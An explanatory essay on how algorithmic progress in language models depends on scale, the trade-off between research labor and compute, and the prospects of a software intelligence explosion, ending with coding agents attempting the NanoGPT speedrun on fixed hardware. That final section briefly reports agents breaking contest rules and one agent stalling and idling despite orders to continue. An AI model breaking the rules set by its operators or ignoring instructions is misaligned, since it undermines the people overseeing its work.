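The loss of a language model usually falls as a power of compute toward a floor. This floor is the irreducible loss, which no model can beat because text is partly unpredictable. Let the loss above the floor be a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the gain gives

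f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute.

For an invented example, measure compute in multiples of a small test run and let the old method's loss above the floor be 4·C^(−0.05). Method A has the same exponent and always needs half the compute. Method B has a loss of 4·C^(−0.10), so its gain is the square root of C:

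| Compute used by the old method | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 |

With 100 units of compute, the old method's loss above the floor is 4 × 100^(−0.05), or 3.18. Method B reaches the same loss with 10 units, since 4 × 10^(−0.10) is also 3.18. But a researcher who could run only the small test would choose Method A.

### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

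Anson Ho and colleagues assumed a constant gain when they estimated the rate of progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted formulas of the form

loss = A / (N·e^(nt))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" treats better methods as equivalent to increasing the number of parameters at a yearly rate n and the amount of training text at a yearly rate d. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at rate n + d. The paper found that this compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

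At that rate, methods would have improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

They also divided the credit between scale and methods using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This avoids the problem of two ablations in which different causes each appear to account for nine-tenths of the improvement. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, larger models and more text account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across their comparisons, scale usually accounts for 60% to 95%.

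Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main operation | The same normalization afterwards | 1.87 |
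| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU nonlinearity | GELU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the step size | Older schedule | Under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains don't multiply. If they did, going back to the older nonlinearity, normalization, position encoding and schedule together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this kind of test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T, so the test would exaggerate the engine's improvement.

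At this scale, the modern transformer's combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The experiments left out three improvements, for which published estimates are about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Multiplying 7.9 by all three estimates gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

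### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

Much of the missing gain may come from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, equivalent to about 81 tokens. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

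The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these values, the formula for f(C) gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, which is close to 0.093, so the later improvements reduced the compute that transformers need by a nearly constant factor.

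Published translation results also suggest a large gain in compute efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the training compute figures reported in the original transformer paper. For English to German, the basic transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and scored higher than a system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. For English to French, a larger transformer roughly matched a system that used 52 times as much compute. Both older systems combined several networks, which makes the comparisons less fair.

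Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at only 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula gives transformers the same exponents as older networks, so they could not have found a gain that grows much with scale. Formulas with changing exponents fitted the data almost as well, so the historical results are evidently too noisy to show whether the gain is constant.

Experiments also have not settled whether architecture generally affects scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had steeper scaling curves than LSTMs, but also two studies that found little change in exponents between architectures.

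### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Later researchers traced the Kaplan team's result partly to the small scale of its experiments and to how it counted parameters.

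Gundlach and colleagues calculate what the mistake would have cost, using Hoffmann's fitted loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 10²³ FLOP, their version of Kaplan's rule gives a model with 222 billion parameters, trained on 75 billion tokens of text. Minimizing the loss directly gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. In the first model, the shortage of text adds 0.37 to the loss and the limited number of parameters adds 0.06. In the second, these amounts are 0.17 and 0.14, so the total loss is lower for the same compute.

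The gain from switching rules depends heavily on scale:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

The Chinchilla rule needed no new chip, but experiments below 10²⁰ FLOP would have given researchers little reason to look for it.

These gains assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many may not have. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while the rule would have given it over 500 billion parameters. By the same formula, following the rule at GPT-3's compute budget would have used 11 times as much compute as needed, while OpenAI's actual choice used only about 3 times as much as needed.

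### Fast progress and no progress from the same history

Gundlach and colleagues then reconstruct the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical compute in 2023. They estimate 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else. These multiply to about 3,400, or 3,360 before rounding. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare logarithms:

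ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone for 72%.

Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstruction's total, but it covers only 2014 to 2023, while the reconstruction covers 2012 to 2023. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a factor of about 93,000, so the gap over equal periods is closer to 28-fold.

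Any yearly rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison, so two correct calculations can give different rates for the same work. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, increasing its compute 4.1-fold each time but adding no new ideas. Compared with an LSTM, the company's method appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so that comparison gives a rate of zero.

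A rate of progress measured while compute was growing is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing. At a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reconstructed gain from better methods is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, makes the same point with figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, which reported a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of 13 months. Spreading it over 2012 to 2023 would give 18 months. Most of the gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and a laboratory that already uses transformers can't get that part of the gain again.

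### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the MIT scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet. The final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100s. The reconstruction extends lines fitted below about 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a small error in slope becomes a large error over that range. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the lines' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860, but the two ideas still account for most of the gain.

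The results have also changed between versions of the paper. Epoch AI took its figures of 6.3 and 26 for the transformer's gain from an earlier version, which extrapolated to a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The revision stops at 2023 levels of compute, which explains part of the difference. The account of where the gain comes from has changed less than the numbers. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the first version, already attributed most of the gain to ideas that work better at larger scales.

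The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. Each had a single layer, which beat two layers in the team's tests, but few people have studied how to make LSTMs scale well, whereas researchers spent years learning how to do this for transformers. Small choices can matter a lot, and removing dropout reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The comparison may also be unfair to transformers, because the networks saw only 128 tokens at a time and transformers tend to gain more from longer passages.

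The assumed floor of 1.9 is less of a problem. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fits with values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found little change in the exponents or the total gain.

### Why published rates disagree

Estimates for recent models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined benchmark score, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, and the median slope gives 16-fold.

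Ho also revisited the question for Epoch AI, where his best guess is now about tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | Small training runs with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | LSTMs to modern transformers at growing compute, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 |
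| Epoch AI | 10, with a range of 2 to 50 | All training of current models |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 | Matching existing models with less compute, 2023–2025 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. MIRI's rate is for matching performance that someone has already reached. A small model can do this by learning from a larger one, whose training MIRI does not count. MIRI also includes training after the main run, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. That training can raise scores a great deal, but the models then use more compute per answer. Developers can also choose training data that resemble the benchmarks.

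*Pretraining progress is mostly data* leaves out most of these gains, so a low rate is unsurprising. Its experiments also kept passage length and tokenization fixed, and the runs were too small to show the full benefit of methods meant for larger ones.

High estimates can also rest on very few models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million. MIRI forecasts a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is more cautious than the title of its paper.

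Ho thinks his 2024 estimate may also have been badly wrong, because of an objection by Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that everyone publishing at a given time has equally good methods. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the formula attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates progress in methods, but it overestimates that progress if small laboratories make up for a lack of compute with better methods. Ho says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which would turn an eight-month halving time into six years.

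Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone can produce a tenfold gain every year. That rate would mean a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain the difference. Data seem the better explanation for the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

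A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips most needs to know how much it could improve on the best current methods with the compute it already has. None of the high estimates measures this.

### What a small test can miss

If the MIT team's fitted lines also held for very small runs, an LSTM and a transformer would perform equally well at about 10¹³ FLOP. IBM's mid-1990s workstation would have needed about a day to do that much computation. This estimate is rough because the team fitted the lines to runs a thousand times larger. Still, someone who had invented the transformer in 1995 and trained it for a day might reasonably have seen no advantage over an LSTM and abandoned it.

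Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale. They tested several advances on language models of two sizes. The advances they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This trend fits their theory, but the compute-dependent advances did not clearly help at either size.

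Researchers also disagree about which ideas are compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, while the MIT reconstruction gives them a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ. One reports a gain of 7 with 10²² FLOP, and the other reports 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP. If either study is right, the MIT reconstruction understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

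Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is at large scale. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training text helps when compute is scarce, but that the benefit shrinks with scale until it is better not to filter. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

A better test would use each method to train models of several sizes and compare how quickly the loss falls as size increases. The small models in the MIT experiments would have been enough to reveal the transformer's advantage this way, but not the Chinchilla rule's, because that gain barely changes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and then grows quickly.

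Forethought points out that scale-dependence has two opposite implications for research on fixed hardware. Past progress owed much to growing compute, so progress should be slower without that growth. But today's largest machines may already be big enough for researchers to recognize ideas that nobody could have recognized on smaller ones. Researchers could then keep finding such ideas for some time after the supply of chips stopped growing, as long as they could use enough of the existing chips to test them.

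## How far more research effort can replace computing power

Suppose that a company's stock of chips stops growing just as AI systems take over its research. It soon has the equivalent of a hundred times as many people designing experiments and studying the results, but the experiments still have to run on the same chips. If those chips can do 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, the company can divide them up in very different ways:

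10²⁷ / 10²⁵ = 100 large runs

10²⁷ / 10²¹ = 1,000,000 small runs

Each large run would use about a fiftieth as much compute as the largest training runs of 2025, and each small run would use about as much as training GPT-2 did. No human staff could design and interpret a million experiments a year, so AI labor would make the small runs much more useful, but it could not raise the number of large runs above 100.

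AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (reported in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If the amount of hardware is fixed, that compute has to be taken from other uses, such as experiments.

### A formula for the trade-off

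Economists often describe trade-offs like this with a production function:

F = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 1/(1 − r).

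Let a be 0.5, keep K at 1, and raise L from 1 to 100:

| Elasticity | r | F with 100 times the labor | F with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | No limit |

In the first row, the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98

More labor can shrink only the 0.005, so F never passes 1/0.5, or 2. A commuter who spends half an hour on a bus and half an hour on a train has the same problem. However fast the train becomes, the whole trip still takes at least half an hour. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula breaks down and economists use its limit, which here is the square root of K × L.)

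Two inputs are substitutes if their elasticity of substitution is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one eventually cancels the benefit of adding more of the other.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages:

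ln(K / L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu first estimated it at 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times (2^2.58) as much compute per employee.

For their second estimate, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and counted how many of these the company could run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

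The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while the largest runs grew. Companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the data, companies did not respond by running fewer of these experiments, which looks like complementarity.

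However, Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data could not have shown companies running fewer of them. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were the same every year, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates.

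The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu counted better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, the elasticity dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although the elasticity is now below 1 instead of above it. For moderate increases in labor, the difference between 0.89 and 1 is small. With a at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in labor would raise F about 7-fold at an elasticity of 0.89, compared with 10-fold at 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

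The value matters because some people expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. A value of λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, and φ says how past improvements affect the search for new ones. If labor and compute are complements, F has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if φ is greater than 1. In that case a human staff of constant size could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If labor and compute are substitutes, the condition is only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they consider possible.

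### Whether research has a ceiling like a factory's

Without a good estimate for AI research, some people borrow one from the rest of the economy. A post by Epoch AI cites an elasticity of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, and argues that with such a value an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to r ≈ −0.4. With a at 0.5, the ceiling on F is

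0.5^(1/r) = 2^(1/0.4) ≈ 5.7

so even unlimited labor would make research less than six times as fast.

Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that factory data typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Economists also find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because people need time to reorganize production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might do that in days or weeks.

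Davidson also thinks research offers more ways to make do with limited resources than a factory does. Researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. The factory estimates cover increases in the number of workers but not in their ability. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times as fast.

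Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. Compute would then do little to slow an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will at some point make training compute 100,000 times as effective within a year. His arguments are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but his own range for r is a judgment based on his reasoning and conversations with researchers, and nobody has measured it.

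The weight a matters as much as the elasticity. In a comment on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reader imagines a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. With r at −0.4 and a at 0.5, Bob would calculate that no number of colleagues could make progress six times as fast as he does alone. Real companies presumably do much better than that. Bob's mistake is to assume that labor and compute are equally scarce where he starts:

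| Weight on compute, a | Ceiling on F when r = −0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 |

Bob should use a very low a, because he has plenty of compute and almost no labor. For a real company, a can be roughly estimated from spending, since a firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models. If the rest counts as compute, a is about two-thirds and the ceiling falls to 2.8. Davidson found the reader's objection fairly compelling against the simple formula, but less compelling if K stands for near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute.

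Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who ran Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, disagree. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), they find an intelligence explosion implausible, although they expect AI to make the economy double every year or two. Besiroglu's evidence, quoted in a comment on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that software and hardware have improved at strikingly similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and in other kinds of software as well.

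One would expect similar rates if programmers could find better algorithms only as fast as new chips let them test ideas, or if growing investment drove progress in both. Steady trends cannot distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that they cannot show how much each factor contributed to past breakthroughs.

Some forecasts avoid the dispute by leaving experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI replaces human thinking, and notes that compute for experiments could hold progress back. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model that includes only labor will overstate the case for an intelligence explosion if experiments matter and don't get much cheaper. Davidson and Houlden do include compute for experiments in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion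 be?* They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten.

### Cheaper experiments and scarce large ones

Better algorithms work partly like extra chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given performance, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. It can also run up to twice as many AI researchers, if the method makes them cheaper to run as well. Doubling both K and L doubles F at any elasticity:

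[a(2K)ʳ + (1 − a)(2L)ʳ]^(1/r) = 2F

The limit therefore rises as the algorithms improve. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the objection that limited compute will stop an explosion, because that objection depends on an essential input staying fixed.

But better algorithms do not let a company run more of some experiments. If a near-frontier run is defined as one that uses a hundredth of the year's compute, the company can do 100 a year however efficient its methods become. Better algorithms improve both these runs and the largest model, so the ratio between the two stays the same. If new ideas need tests of that size, K stays fixed and the ceiling applies again.

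In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant argues that the field has already tested the bottleneck idea, since the compute used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without either compute or research effort becoming a hard limit. Another replies that if researchers had received all that compute but could never run anything larger than AlexNet, the extra compute would probably have stopped helping at some point.

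Davidson also replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now do fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument against the claim that only the number of such experiments matters. But the experiments also grew enormously over those ten years, and at each new size researchers could see effects they could not have seen before. That growth would stop too if hardware were fixed.

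AI labor could make better use of the few large runs by choosing more carefully what to test. For example, a company with 10²⁷ FLOP could test 100,000 ideas with 10²¹ FLOP each, give the best 1,000 10²³ FLOP each, and give the best 80 of those 10²⁵ FLOP each. More researchers would improve the initial list of ideas and the choices at every stage. But an idea whose benefit appears only in the largest runs would fail the first round, and more researchers could not easily prevent that. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

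Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 does not raise C any further. However, they also suggest that past gains may have depended on scale because companies that were scaling up looked for ideas that suited larger machines. Researchers who expected no more chips would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as entrants in the NanoGPT contests did when the rules changed. If so, the record of a growing industry may overstate how restrictive fixed hardware is.

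### Sutskever on small experiments

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, thinks research needs less compute than people suppose. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that AlexNet was trained on two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's GPUs. The combined peak speed of those 64 GPUs is less than that of one B200. He also said that even the first reasoning models were arguably not the most compute-heavy work in the field.

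A published result usually comes after many unpublished runs, but counting those doesn't weaken his case much. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting AlexNet. Two GPUs running all year would have done about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP is more than 30 million times that.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working as they gave it more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer.

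Patel's objection shows that "enough compute" can mean enough to show that an idea works, to convince a field, or to make money from it. Backpropagation took less than 10 million FLOP to demonstrate in 1986, but the run that convinced computer-vision researchers in 2012 took about 50 billion times as much. Sutskever agrees that in the 1990s people had good ideas but could run only small demonstrations, which persuaded nobody. The transformer beat older translation systems with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to from 2020, took roughly 100,000 times as much. Sutskever also accepts that the best systems benefit from much more compute, especially when every company uses the same approach.

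Showing that an idea works should therefore be easy on a large fixed stock of chips. Automated researchers would not have to convince a skeptical profession either, but they would still face a similar problem in deciding which promising ideas deserved the next large run.

Sutskever's answer to Patel was mostly about how much compute he has. He said his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while larger rivals spend much of their money serving customers and spread their research across many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI alone reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever said his company had enough compute to convince itself and others, but he didn't explain how a small test would distinguish the next transformer from an idea that stops working at scale. He also obviously benefits if people believe a smaller company can make the next breakthrough.

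### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would likely be a bottleneck, because companies would still have to wait for experiments to run. The interviews also suggested that AI labor could probably get significantly more insight out of limited compute.

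These answers rule out very little. If a is 0.5, a 900-fold increase in labor raises F about 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 30-fold at 1 and 240-fold at 2. A researcher could reasonably call compute a bottleneck in all three cases, because even a 240-fold increase is far below 900-fold.

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports conversations with eight people from companies, nonprofits and universities. Their predictions about automation differed greatly. One possible obstacle mentioned was the compute needed to run AI agents, particularly those that run their own experiments.

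### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI already speeds up its own development. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, three effects multiplied together have to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

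The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, estimated from how the capability index rises with training compute. The effect of capability on research productivity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

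Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage at the start of that period, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

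The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms for current models improve tenfold a year. If they do, and research inputs still triple each year, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the reported gain. But research inputs have probably more than tripled each year since coding agents spread, which would push the threshold back up.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration if labor and compute are complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.5, a 1% increase in labor at first raises F by 0.5%. After labor has grown a hundredfold, another 1% increase raises F by only 0.01%. Progress could therefore speed up at first, then slow once experiments become the limit.

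Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are weaker than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

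Asking managers about the effect of doubling labor probably wouldn't reveal the elasticity, though. With a at 0.5, doubling labor raises F by a factor of 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 at 1 and 1.46 at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. With a hundred times the labor, the factors are 2, 10 and 30. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could give one team a hundred times as much AI labor and the same chips as before.

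## What AI research agents have found on fixed hardware

Several groups have let coding agents do machine-learning research with a fixed supply of chips. Their results give some idea of what AI agents can discover without new hardware.

### Two agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the best-documented attempt. For two weeks, the company let two coding agents, Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.7), use its idle chips to compete in a branch of the NanoGPT speedrun. This branch counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants all train the same 124-million-parameter model on the same text, and may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the parameters' starting values and the step-size schedule.

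The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 40% of that peak, the total comes to

14,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, roughly four times what AlexNet took. The best human entry reached the target loss in 2,990 steps. Claude Code lowered the record to 2,930, a reduction of 2%, and Codex reached 2,950.

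Both agents built on methods that people had submitted to the contest. Both final recipes use one of these methods, Contra-Muon, which is a variant of the Muon optimizer. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect's staff had restarted the agent, which then looked through the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a session.

In another session, every idea had to pass a novelty check, so the agents could not simply recombine published methods. They wrote up many ideas, but none improved the baseline.

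The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but they kept adding parts, and only about 5% of the runs tested whether a recipe worked as well without one of its parts. A thorough round of such tests on Claude Code's final recipe, with some retuning, removed harmful parts and saved about 20 steps, equal to a third of its lead over the human record.

Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, but also when agents broke the rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Claude Code often stopped to ask for directions despite orders to continue, and sat idle for about 22 hours in its first session. Prime Intellect calls the study "more of a lower bound" on what agents can do, because it was put together casually and the company already had more promising results from other experiments. But the agents might have done worse without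 the interventions.

### Known ideas and faster code

A year earlier, agents had trouble even reproducing the speedrun's old records. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the next. The score is

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

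If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reaches 9.2 has recovered 40% of the speedup. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best agent recovered about 40% when given a pseudocode description of the improvement, and about 46% when also given a description in words and a short paper.

The hints gave the agents the idea, so a lack of ideas cannot explain the 54% of the speedup they failed to recover. The agents often wrote programs that crashed, and giving them instructions for an unfamiliar software tool made their results slightly worse. When an agent had to build on its own earlier programs, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. These agents used models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark mostly measures copying.

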